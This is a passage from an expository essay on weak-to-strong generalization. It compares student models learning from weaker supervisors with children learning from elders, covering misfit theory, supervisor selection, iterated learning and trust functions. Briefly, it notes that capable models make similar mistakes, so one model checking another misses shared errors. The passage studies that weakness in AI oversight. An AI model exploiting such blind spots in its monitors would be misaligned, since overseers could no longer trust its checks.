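Some human mistakes would be close to random, as when a tired reviewer presses the wrong button or misreads a line, and a student should be able to filter out many of them. Mistakes that come from not understanding the work are more likely to follow a pattern. A reviewer who misses one kind of security flaw, for example, might be right about 95% of programs but wrong about nearly all of those with the flaw, where the student most needs help. Having the same person review ten times as many programs would only make the pattern clearer.

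People who can't judge the substance of an answer may instead judge how long or confident it is. When Burns and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier, it tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context may have made some of them easier for small models. If human raters relied on length similarly, their labels would contain the kind of mistake that students learned fastest.

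Second-language learners' errors suggest that human mistakes can be partly random and partly patterned. Hudson Kam and Newport describe early Hawaiian Pidgin, in which most speakers usually put the verb between the subject and the object, but Japanese speakers sometimes put it last and Filipino speakers sometimes put it first. A listener who knew a speaker's first language could predict which other order that speaker would use but not when. In a mixed group, the usual order could remain the most common while the alternatives varied from speaker to speaker.

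This suggests that people with different backgrounds might supervise better together than people with the same training. If their mistakes differ, the correct answer can still be the most common one even when no single person is reliable. On a yes-or-no question, however, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so differences between them help only if most are right. A varied group also would not help with a flaw that none of its members can recognize. Simon's parents both favored the wrong handshape for a vehicle, so having two teachers did not protect him from that error.

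People could also label only what they understand. Burns and colleagues tested something like this by fine-tuning models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Leaving out the hard cases prevents a teacher from passing on consistent mistakes about them, but the student must then work out from the easy cases alone what the teacher would have wanted.

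## What the heir brings to learning

A student can copy a mistake only if it can represent that mistake. If a supervisor is always wrong about long questions but the student doesn't represent a question's length, the student will probably treat long questions like short ones and do better than its supervisor. Limits like this help explain why a student trained to copy its supervisor can fail to pick up the supervisor's mistakes.

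### Mistakes the student cannot fit

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) calculated how much a student gains in this way. They treat a model as having two parts. The first comes from pretraining and turns each question into a list of numbers called its *representation*. The second combines those numbers into an answer, and fine-tuning adjusts only this part. They compare a rich representation to speaking several languages. Someone who knows Spanish and French can learn Italian largely by recombining what she already knows, while someone who knows only English has less to reuse.

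Fine-tuning searches for the combination closest to the supervisor's labels. The *misfit* is the average squared difference that remains between the student's answers and those labels. If we measure error the same way, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the bound described earlier.

The proof can be pictured in a room where each point is a possible set of answers and the student can reach only the points on a tabletop. The correct answers are a point on the table, and the supervisor's labels are a point above it. Training moves the student to the point on the table nearest the labels, which is directly below them. The three points form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the supervisor's squared distance from the correct answers equals the student's squared distance from them plus the squared height of the labels above the table.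 That squared height is the misfit, so the student's squared distance is smaller than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit.

For example, suppose the labels are off by 2 along the table and by 1 in height. The supervisor's squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. The student drops the height error but keeps the error along the table, so its squared error is 4. If the labels are instead off by 1 along the table and 2 in height, the supervisor's squared error is still 5, but the student's is 1. The student keeps a mistake about long questions if it tracks length, because the mistake then lies along the table; otherwise the mistake is in the height and the student drops it.

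The result depends on four assumptions:

- The error is squared error, which suits tasks where the model predicts a quantity.
- The student can reach any blend of two sets of answers that it can reach separately. Mathematicians call such a set *convex*. This holds when fine-tuning adjusts only a final layer that adds up weighted signals, but generally not when it changes the whole network. If the set is convex but has edges or curves, unlike an endless tabletop, the gain can be larger than the misfit.
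- The correct answers are among those the student can reach.
- The student finds the best possible fit to the labels across all questions, including those it never saw.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version without the last two assumptions. It adds error terms that shrink as the student's representation improves and the number of labels grows. The researchers assume nothing about why the supervisor makes its mistakes.

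In tests on 100 artificial tasks, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. The two also matched closely when small models supervised a much larger one in predicting properties of molecules, such as how well they dissolve. On one set of molecules, Charikar and colleagues trained the large model separately on labels from eight small ones. To choose among the students, they subtracted each student's misfit from its supervisor's error. The student with the smallest result was the most accurate. But someone must already have correct answers to measure each supervisor's error.

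Language-model experiments mostly involve choosing between answers, which the original result did not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to a family of error measures that includes cross-entropy. They still had to assume convexity, which most real networks lack. For classification without convexity, they obtained a similar result for averages of several strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

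### When the student drops something correct

A misfit improves the student only if the labels the student fails to fit are wrong. Charikar and colleagues tested the opposite case by swapping the models, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one. The labels were now almost entirely right, including most of those the student failed to fit, so the misfit measured how much worse the student was than its supervisor.

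A similar reversal occurred without swapping the models when pretraining was cut from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one, and it lost accuracy as a student. In this theory, a student's strength therefore depends on the quality of its representation, which a larger network does not guarantee.

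Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for students that, like the one in the tabletop picture, simply take the nearest point they can reach:

gain = supervisor's error that the student cannot fit − part of the correct answer that the student cannot fit

Suppose the correct answers are also off the table, at a squared height of 2, and the supervisor's squared error is still 5. The student whose squared error was 4 in the earlier example now has 6, which is worse than its supervisor, and the student that had 1 now has 3. Li and Cai also report squared errors of 6 and 3, in an example whose two cases differ only in whether the student can represent the supervisor's larger error.

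### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

A developer may have several possible supervisors, such as models of different sizes or experts from different fields, and the obvious choice is the most accurate. To see how this can fail, return to the simple case where the student can represent the correct answers:

| | Error the student can fit | Error it cannot fit | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
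|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Second supervisor | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The second supervisor is much less accurate, but most of its error never reaches the student. Li and Cai prove that combining supervisors to make their joint labels as accurate as possible can leave the student with many times more avoidable error than the combination that is best for the student. In one set of simulated supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors fell evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some directions. They leave open how often this happens with real models.

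By the same reasoning, a pupil might do better with a teacher whose mistakes seem bizarre to her than with a more accurate teacher whose mistakes seem natural. Extending the reasoning to people is an inference, and it assumes that they ignore what they can't make sense of. The experiments on useless steps give reason to doubt that assumption.

One might hope to find the best supervisor by training a student on each one's labels and comparing the results. Li and Cai show that this can't work in general without some correct answers. They describe two supervisors and two possible versions of the truth, under which everything a researcher could observe is identical: the questions, the labels and the trained students. Their definitions give these squared errors:

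| | If the first version is true | If the second version is true |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Under the first version, supervisor 1 is the better teacher, though its student does worse than the supervisor itself. Under the second version, supervisor 2 is the better teacher. The misfit is 1 in all four cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. In this example, no method can guarantee better than even odds of predicting whether a student will improve on its supervisor, however much unlabelled data a researcher collects.

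A modest number of correct labels would be enough to choose how much weight each supervisor should get. The number of quantities the researcher has to estimate is at most one less than the number of supervisors, whatever the size of the student. This helps more where experts can supply some correct answers than with work that nobody can judge, and Li and Cai warn that a random sample may contain no examples of rare cases. Their proofs cover squared error and students whose answers depend linearly on the labels, and all their experiments use artificial data.

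### Too little training or too few labels

A student may be able to represent a mistake but not learn it, because training ends too soon or the labels don't show enough of it.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed how limited training affects models that predict a number from a weighted sum of features. The models were trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example. Data usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. In photographs, for instance, overall brightness varies much more than the fine grain in one corner. Gradient descent quickly learns the directions with a lot of variation, but it has learned very little about the others when training stops.

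The teacher's training leaves random noise in its weights. A student that starts afresh and learns from the teacher's labels picks up the main directions while damping much of that noise. Wu and colleagues call this *spectral denoising*. They attribute the student's remaining error to a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on by the teacher, and the student's own imperfect training. Denoising reduces the error from the teacher's noise. It does not protect against a systematic mistake in a direction the student learns quickly, and it can also remove a faint but real signal in a direction the student learns slowly.

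Their framework also covers students identical to their teachers or weaker. A stronger teacher's labels can help the student learn faint signals that it could not have separated from noise in the original data. Wu and colleagues argue that language model fine-tuning behaves roughly like their simplified case.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a student needs any advantage over its teacher. In their first model, teacher and student have the same features and training rule, and both train until they fit their data perfectly. The student can still outperform the teacher, depending on how many labels it gets.

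Suppose the student has 1,000 adjustable weights and is trained on 300 of the teacher's labels. Many settings of the weights fit all 300, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest weights overall. That setting ignores anything that doesn't appear in the 300 labeled examples. With very few labels, the student misses most of the teacher's knowledge, while with very many it reproduces the teacher's noise as well. In between, it can lose more noise than knowledge and become more accurate than its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the range of label counts for which this happens. The range depends on the amount of noise and on how unevenly the data vary, and it sometimes splits in two.

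In a second model, the student has more features than the teacher. The filtering then comes from whichever is scarcer, labels or features, which Zeinalpour and Najafi call the *active bottleneck*. If labels are scarcer, adding too many eventually removes the student's advantage, but if features are scarcer, extra labels help because they only make the student's estimates more precise.

Zeinalpour and Najafi cite evidence of a similar limit in real language models. In a large 2025 study, Busbridge and colleagues found that adding teacher-labelled examples past a certain point pushed the student's gain toward zero, even when the student was far more capable than the teacher. The same result follows from Demski's argument about very strong students.

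### Gains from knowing different things

These theories suggest that a student should gain more when its mistakes differ from its supervisor's, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested this on language models. Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82%. The paper therefore measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

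similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two such models that agree on 91% of the questions have a similarity of 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is and, where there are more than two options, which wrong answer it gives.

The experiment paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues, using the confidence loss. The less similar the two models were before training, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Differences in the models' accuracy account for part of this correlation, which weakened to −0.35 after controlling for them. Nobody varied similarity on its own, so the result does not show that lower similarity caused the gains.

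| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also used everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The last row is higher than the usual strong ceiling because supervisors sometimes gave the right answer where even a student trained on correct labels did not. On those questions, students trained on the weak labels were right 42% of the time. They seem to have learned some things from their supervisors that they would not have worked out alone, although on questions with two possible answers, some of their correct answers may have been luck. On questions where the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on correct labels was right, students trained on the weak labels were right 72% of the time.

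The students rejected most of their supervisors' mistakes, but they also rejected more than half of the correct answers that conflicted with their own tendencies. This happened mainly on new questions, where the students fell back more on their earlier tendencies. On the questions used in training, they followed their supervisors' correct answers about as often as they rejected the supervisors' mistakes.

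The same paper compared 130 language models and found that more capable models from different developers make more similar mistakes. If that continues, a model may gain less by learning from another, and people who use one model to check another will miss more shared errors.

### Using labels to identify a familiar task

Some researchers doubt that a student's natural resistance to copying is enough. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a student that can represent its supervisor's mistakes perfectly. In the tabletop picture, the supervisor's labels are then on the table and the misfit is zero, so plain fine-tuning reproduces the mistakes. Keeping the student close to its original settings doesn't solve the problem, because it then keeps some of its own unwanted behavior.

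Their alternative uses the labels only to show which of several familiar things the student should do. In one demonstration, a small model called Falcon 7B had to answer questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. The researchers wanted GPT-3.5, a stronger model, to learn the style without the errors, and they proceeded like this:

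1. They put several of the small model's answers into GPT-3.5's prompt as examples.
2. They asked GPT-3.5 to answer the remaining questions itself. It recognized the style and correctly named Paul Newman.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its own new answers.

GPT-3.5 fine-tuned directly on the small model's answers did worse. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it talked like a pirate but gave no rhymes, although it could find rhymes easily before the fine-tuning.

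Somerstep and colleagues prove that the method works if the desired behavior is a blend of things the student can already do, and if the examples point more strongly to that behavior than to any other. A supervisor trying to teach something new would instead get the familiar behavior most like it. If nobody had ever written like a pirate, GPT-3.5 might have treated the examples as ordinary sailors' speech.

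### Learners who change the language

Human learners also change what they learn. Children who were taught an unusual word order, for example, shifted it toward the one most of the world's languages use. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reviews related experiments in which the word order varied. Adults favored orders that put all the describing words on the same side of the noun, and children favored them more strongly. The review concludes that adults and children differ more in the strength of such preferences than in their kind.

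The tendency to regularize is stronger for language than for closely matched tasks without language, and weaker in children when the invented grammar uses familiar English words. Adults regularize much more when they have reason to think the variation comes from a speaker's mistakes, so a human heir also brings to a lesson an opinion of the elder's reliability.

These preferences can lead an heir to correct an elder or to garble what the elder meant. A preference for regular patterns helped Simon sign better than his parents, but it also leads English-speaking children to say "goed" when their parents say "went".

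Even a weak preference can have a large effect over several generations. The review describes an experiment by Smith and Wonnacott in which adults learned a small language for scenes with moving animals. At first, the plural marker was sometimes *fip* and sometimes *tay*, with no pattern. Each person's descriptions became the next person's training material. Most people reproduced the variation fairly faithfully, but each slightly favored one marker for some animals, and the next person exaggerated that preference. After five generations, most chains had a fixed marker for each animal, a rule no one had intended.

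### Why a long chain can forget its first teacher

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out which languages such chains produce in the long run. Each learner in their model starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible language before hearing any speech. The learner hears some speech from the previous learner, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, chooses one language and uses it to speak to the next learner.

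The result depends on how learners choose a language. *Sampling* learners choose at random in proportion to the updated probabilities, so they choose a language with a 70% probability seven times out of ten. *Maximizing* learners always choose the most probable language. For sampling learners, Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of finding a given language far down the chain equals its prior probability. The first teacher's language makes no difference in the end, because what that teacher said enters the chain only once, while the learners' prior affects every generation.

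Take two languages, A and B, that have different words for everything. Every learner starts out giving A a probability of 80% and B 20%, and hears just one word from the previous speaker. Speakers use a word from the wrong language 10% of the time. The first teacher speaks B. If the first learner hears a B word, the updated probability of B is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69%

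If the learner hears an A word by mistake, the probability of B falls to about 3%. Allowing for both cases, the first learner speaks B about 63% of the time. The chance falls to about 23% after five generations, and after ten it is very close to 20%, B's prior probability. If B was the correct language, the chain has then lost it in about four cases out of five.

Maximizing learners behave differently:

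| Prior probability of A | Long-run share of A with sampling learners | Long-run share of A with maximizing learners |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% |

In a chain of maximizing learners, a slightly stronger prior can change the outcome completely. When the prior for A is 80%, a single B word is enough to make B the more probable language, so each learner adopts the language of the word it hears and the preference for A has no effect. When the prior is 95%, one B word is not enough, so the first learner chooses A whichever word it hears, and B disappears at once.

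The theorem for sampling learners assumes that all learners have the same prior and know how speakers produce their words, including how often they make mistakes. It also assumes that each learns only from the previous generation, and that any language can eventually give way to any other. If learners could never abandon a language, the first teacher's choice might last forever. Hearing more words makes each generation more faithful to the last, which slows the drift but doesn't change where a chain of sampling learners ends up.

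Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes one conclusion easier to reach than another, including memory limits and experience in other areas, and they stress that it need not be inborn. In this sense, pretraining gives a language model a prior too. If each model in a series learned only from its predecessor's labels, the assumptions the models share from pretraining could gradually replace what people taught the first one. This is an extrapolation, because successive models would probably have different priors and fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian learning.

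Learning from several people slows this drift. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* simulated chains with two, five or ten speakers in each generation, in which every learner heard the combined speech of the previous generation. One speaker's accidental habits tended to cancel out another's. With ten speakers, the original two-to-one mixture of plural markers was fairly well preserved after five generations, even though every learner preferred to avoid such variation. When each learner instead copied only one earlier speaker, such as someone of the same gender or social class, each line of speakers developed its own rules as fast as a chain with one person per generation.

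## Whether the heir can check the elder against the world

A learner can avoid one teacher's mistakes by using evidence about the world that doesn't come through that teacher, such as a textbook, other teachers, or the learner's own observations and experiments. *Independent access* means having such evidence.

Sceptics can object to comparing heirs with models on the grounds that heirs can check what they are taught against the world. A father who believes that heavy stones fall faster than light ones may teach this to his daughter, but she can drop two stones and find out. A student model in the basic experiment gets only questions and the supervisor's answers. On this argument, human heirs outgrow their elders' errors because they have other sources of evidence, which a trained model may lack.

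If this is right about people, children should keep more of an elder's errors when they have fewer other sources. But having other sources may not be enough to correct a mistake, because the evidence has to bear on that mistake and the learner has to believe it over the teacher.

### Homework help from anxious parents

Most children learn math both at school and at home, and some have parents who dread the subject. *Intergenerational Effects of Parents' Math Anxiety on Children's Math Achievement and Anxiety* (Maloney, Ramirez and colleagues, 2015) studied 438 American first and second graders at 29 schools. The children took math tests near the start and end of the school year. Their parents rated their own math anxiety from 1 to 5 and reported how often they helped with math homework.

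When parents helped about once a week, their math anxiety had no relation to how much math their children learned. When parents helped about every day, each extra point of anxiety went with a final score about 2.8 points lower, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 4.6. The average child gained 12 or 13 points over the year, so each point of anxiety corresponded to more than a fifth of a year's progress. Parents' math anxiety did not predict how well their children learned to read.

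This partly fits the argument about independent access. Children who got little help at home learned mostly at school, where a parent's difficulties could do less harm. But all the children went to school, and their lessons did not fully protect those whose anxious parents helped often, so a second source may do little good when the first keeps competing with it.

The anxious parents probably weren't teaching wrong answers, because most adults can add and subtract numbers under 20. Maloney and colleagues suggest that these parents may show frustration or insist on methods that conflict with the school's. They therefore only loosely resemble a supervisor that gives wrong labels. The study is also correlational, so something else about these families could explain the result. Shared genes might make both parent and child anxious, for example, but genes alone would not explain why the link appeared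 only when parents helped often.

Later research has only partly explained the link between parents' math anxiety and their children's math performance. *Controlling-Supportive Homework Help Partially Explains the Relation between Parents' Math Anxiety* (Retanal, Johnston and colleagues) attributes some of it to parents helping with homework in a controlling way. *A parent's math anxiety predicts their child's math performance* (Dolan, 2023) reports on a study of hundreds of families in which parents' anxiety predicted children's math performance regardless of the parents' own math skills, for reasons that remained unclear.

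### A math app for families

If outside material can make up for an anxious parent, supplying it should weaken the link. Berkowitz and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Math at home adds up to achievement in school*, randomly assigning the families of 587 first graders to use either a math app or a reading app. The math app provided short stories with problems for parent and child to solve together. They reported that it raised math achievement over the year, especially for children of anxious parents.

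Frank (2016), in *Comment on "Math at home adds up to achievement in school"*, reanalyzed the data and found no significant effect on math performance. Across all the children, the math group gained about 0.85 of a school grade and the reading group about 0.77, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the dispute concerns the anxious families. If an app has a significant effect in one group of families and a non-significant effect in another, the two effects may be about the same size, so researchers have to test the difference between them directly. The original researchers replied in *Response to Comment on "Math at home adds up to achievement in school"* (2016) that Frank had found no mistakes in their analyses, and they stood by their conclusions.

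The researchers then followed the children through third grade. Sparks (2018), in *Breaking the Link Between Parents' Math Anxiety and Students' Progress*, reports that families used the apps once or twice a week in the first year but only once or twice a month by the third. Even so, children of math-anxious parents who had the math app kept learning math as fast as children whose parents were comfortable with it. Children of math-anxious parents who had the reading app learned significantly less each year than children of confident parents.

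This result may not be evidence for independent access, because the app may have worked by changing how the parents taught, without giving the children any way to check them. The app's stories came from outside the family, but parents read them with their children. After three years the anxious parents still dreaded math, but they expected more of their children and thought math more valuable for them.

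A newer trial makes it more plausible that home materials can raise scores. The University of Chicago describes a six-month experiment in which 459 families of preschoolers received math apps, a kit of games and activities, or neither. The Learning Agency reports that the apps raised math scores by about 0.20 standard deviations six months later. That gain would move a typical child up about four places in a national ranking of 100.

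### Textbooks and teachers' knowledge

Textbooks offer a more direct test, because a pupil can read a correct explanation that the teacher never understood. In an early draft of *Africa's Skill Tragedy*, Bietenbeck, Piopiunik and Wiederhold found that a teacher's ignorance mattered more to pupils who had textbooks. It should have mattered less if independent access made up for teachers' errors.

One study used test results from 74,708 sixth graders and 8,742 teachers in 13 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Pupils with knowledgeable teachers may also have richer parents or better schools, so the researchers compared each pupil's own results in math and reading. If teachers' knowledge helps pupils learn, a pupil whose math teacher knows more about math than her reading teacher knows about reading should do better in math than in reading. This comparison removes the effect of anything about the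 pupil that influences both subjects equally.

A teacher who knew one standard deviation more about the subject raised pupils' scores by about 0.03 standard deviations. In a 2015 version of the paper, which corrects for errors in the tests, the figure is 0.04. On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, these are gains of three or four points.

Teachers' knowledge made substantially more difference to the scores of pupils who had textbooks, and textbooks raised scores only when the teacher knew the subject well. Bietenbeck and colleagues suspect that many teachers knew too little to make good use of a book. They estimated that raising a country's teachers to the level of the most knowledgeable country's would improve scores by at most 0.05 standard deviations, but that supplying more textbooks at the same time could improve them by up to 0.20. In the published version, Bietenbeck and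 colleagues (2018) emphasize a different condition and conclude that teachers' knowledge helps only in the more developed African countries.

The small average effect may not mean that pupils easily overcome a teacher's ignorance, because these pupils were learning very little. Only 30% could choose the right calculation for finding how many pages remain in a 130-page book after the first 78. In such conditions, teachers who know a subject may not pass much of it on, and pupils may not learn much from books either.

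In a randomized trial in Kenya, free textbooks did not help the average pupil, but they did help pupils who were already doing well. The researchers thought most of the others found the English-language books too hard to read. Heirs who surpass their elders are more likely to come from the group that could use the books, so the average result may hide the cases that matter most here. Whether an heir can check an elder against a book depends partly on whether the heir can understand the book.

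### How children decide whom to believe

A child who hears two conflicting claims has to choose between them, often without any way to check either. In a 2005 study by Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris, preschoolers watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The adults then gave conflicting names to objects the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate speaker and accept her answers, but three-year-olds did not. In another experiment, both age groups preferred a speaker who knew the names of familiar objects to one who admitted not knowing them.

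In a 2006 study by Vikram Jaswal and Leslie Neely, preschoolers preferred to learn new words from an adult rather than a child when both had been accurate, but they preferred the child when the adult had been wrong and the child right.

In these experiments, a little independent access to the facts helped children judge claims they could not check. They already knew what the familiar objects were called, so they could tell which speaker was unreliable. An heir might do the same with an elder, noticing errors on familiar subjects and becoming more doubtful about the rest.

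However, the children in these experiments always had someone better to believe. Young children can be very trusting when there is only one speaker. In 2010, Jaswal and colleagues had an adult hide a sticker under one of two cups and tell three-year-olds it was under the other. Many of the children kept searching where the adult told them to, even after repeatedly finding that cup empty. The children who copied useless steps after a warning also had only one adult to learn from.

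Teaching can even discourage a learner from looking for other evidence. In 2011, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy that could squeak and do several other things. An adult first taught some of the children how to make it squeak. Others saw an adult discover the squeak by accident, had the lesson cut short, or saw no demonstration. The children who received the full lesson mostly made the toy squeak, while the others explored more widely and found more of what it could do.

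Exploring less is reasonable when the teacher is competent, because the teacher would presumably have shown anything else interesting the toy did. But when the teacher doesn't know what the toy can do, the child takes that ignorance as evidence that there is nothing more to find, and doesn't explore enough to discover otherwise. Children who overheard the adult teaching another child also explored less, but those who overheard the adult teaching another adult did not. The second group seem to have inferred that a lesson for an adult might leave out things a child would need to know.

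### Surpassing an elder without outside evidence

Simon is the hardest case for the view that heirs need independent access, because he surpassed his parents' signing with no other source of ASL. Looking at the world would not have helped him much, since only other signers could have shown him which handshape they use for a car.

The boy learned the correct forms without fluent signers where his parents' mistakes were inconsistent. He did not learn the correct handshape for vehicles, for which both parents favored the same wrong one. Meeting one fluent signer might have been enough to correct him.

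An independent source of information therefore matters most when the elder's errors are consistent. A child can correct such errors through other people or new experience. A strong student model could correct them using what it learned before training on its supervisor's labels.

### Whether pretraining counts as independent access

The cleanest test of this possibility is the experiment with AlexNet and the DINO image models, in which Burns and colleagues ruled out labels in pretraining. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for differently cropped and altered versions of the same photograph, so the network learns which visual features tend to go together.

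AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs for training, and Burns and colleagues tested the students on 10,000 others:

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Stronger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The stronger model improved on AlexNet by more percentage points but closed a smaller share of its gap, because its ceiling was much higher.

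AlexNet had no part in the student's pretraining, so the photographs gave the student evidence independent of its teacher. That evidence seems to have been enough for the student to correct some of AlexNet's mistakes, presumably by giving similar photographs the same label.

A person can come to doubt a specific lesson years later and look for evidence that would settle it, as a daughter might check her father's claim by dropping stones. The student model did not check AlexNet's labels this way. The photographs affected only its starting point, and after that it learned only from the labels. In these experiments, a student model's independent evidence comes before the teacher's labels.

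The photographs also depended partly on people. DINO's training pictures came from ImageNet, which researchers built by searching for images of particular categories, so people had already decided which kinds of thing were worth photographing and telling apart.

This matters more for language models, whose pretraining text is mostly human writing. That text is independent of the supervisor when a small model supervises GPT-4, but much less so when people supervise a model. A mistake peculiar to one rater will usually conflict with what other people have written, so the model has evidence against it, but a misconception most people share will appear in both the labels and the text.

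Some text records observations that its authors may not have understood. Tables of measurements, error messages and the results of failed experiments can all contradict common beliefs. A model that learns to predict them may pick up regularities that no individual writer noticed. Developers can also give models more direct evidence by training them on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass tests. This kind of evidence is plentiful in programming and mathematics but scarce in subjects where no such check exists.

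Burns and colleagues also tested whether more unlabeled evidence would help. They returned to ChatGPT's preference data, where students had done badly, and trained each student to predict the text of the conversations before it saw any weak labels. They included both good and bad conversations and removed the human ratings. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. Contact with the subject helped the student avoid its teacher's mistakes without anyone telling it which answers were right, but most of the gap remained.

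### Trust functions

The preschoolers in Koenig and Harris's experiment judged a speaker on words they knew, then used that judgment on words they didn't. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, gave strong students something similar, although the comparison with children is an inference. A *trust function* estimates how likely each of a weak teacher's answers is to be correct. The method has four steps:

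1. The weak teacher answers questions from a dataset with known correct answers, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the teacher's internal signals as it finishes each answer. A small network learns to predict from these signals whether the answer is right.
3. The teacher answers new questions for which the student will have no correct answers, and the small network gives each answer a trust score between 0 and 1.
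4. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

The first step provides the independent access, because the correct answers come from outside the teacher. They show what the teacher's signals look like when it is wrong. A trust function can accept one of a teacher's answers and reject the next, whereas the children in the experiments decided whether to trust a speaker as a whole.

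Burns and colleagues had little success selecting answers by the teacher's own confidence. They kept only the 5–20% of labels about which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70–80%. A teacher can also be confident but wrong, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues rely on other researchers' evidence that a model's internal signals may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones in such cases.

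They tested trust functions on general knowledge, mathematics and chess. The table gives some of the results for their largest students.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Trained on unfiltered labels | Trained on trusted labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
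| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure success by *recovery*, which differs from PGR because it starts from the student's own score before training:

recovery = (trained student − untrained student) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − untrained student)

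For OLMo2-13B on general knowledge, recovery is (80.9 − 73.8) ÷ (81.2 − 73.8), or 96%. PGR would be 0.99, but it would have been 0.81 without any training, because the student started far ahead of its teacher. Recovery therefore gives a better idea of what the labels contributed.

On general knowledge, students trained on trusted labels matched those trained on correct labels in five of eight teacher-student pairs and beat them in one. With the smallest Qwen model as the teacher, about 98% of the labels the trust function kept were correct. In a simpler method, the researchers showed the teacher five worked examples and kept the answers it was most confident about. Recovery was 93% with Qwen3-14B but only 55% with OLMo2-13B.

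The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks. A teacher that solved about 4% of the competition problems helped a student approach the score it would have reached with correct labels. But the training problems came from a different set, and training on unfiltered labels already gave a recovery of about 84%. The trust function raised this to 91%, although only about 69% of the labels it kept were correct.

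In chess, Qwen3-14B did better with trusted labels than with correct ones. This is possible because the trust function chose different puzzles as well as better labels. It favored easier puzzles, but when Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose equally easy puzzles without the trust function, the largest students did not improve. When they replaced the roughly 5% of kept moves that the dataset marked as wrong with the official answers, the student's score fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Many of the replaced moves were as good as the official answers or better, so the dataset was an imperfect standard.

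Uzunoğlu and colleagues also let each chess student become the next student's teacher. At the end of this chain, Qwen3-14B reached 48.2%, compared with 39.1% in a similar chain without trust functions.

A developer using this method has to decide how much trust is enough. With a small set of correct answers from the new task, Uzunoğlu and colleagues estimate the error rate above any given trust score and add a safety margin:

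upper limit on errors = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of checked answers above that score, and δ is the acceptable chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit. If 500 checked answers contain 4% errors and δ is 5%, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points and the limit is 9.5%. A developer who will accept 10% errors can use that trust score. The guarantee holds for a score chosen in advance, so it weakens if the developer tries many scores and picks the most convenient one. In one test with a 10% limit, this procedure kept about 16% of the teacher's answers.

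Trust functions reduce how much independent access a student needs, but someone must still supply correct answers to related questions. A trust function can transfer to a new dataset in the same format, such as another set of multiple-choice questions, but it works less well on a different kind of task. It may also miss errors that the teacher, like an elder who is sincerely mistaken, produces in exactly the same way as correct answers.

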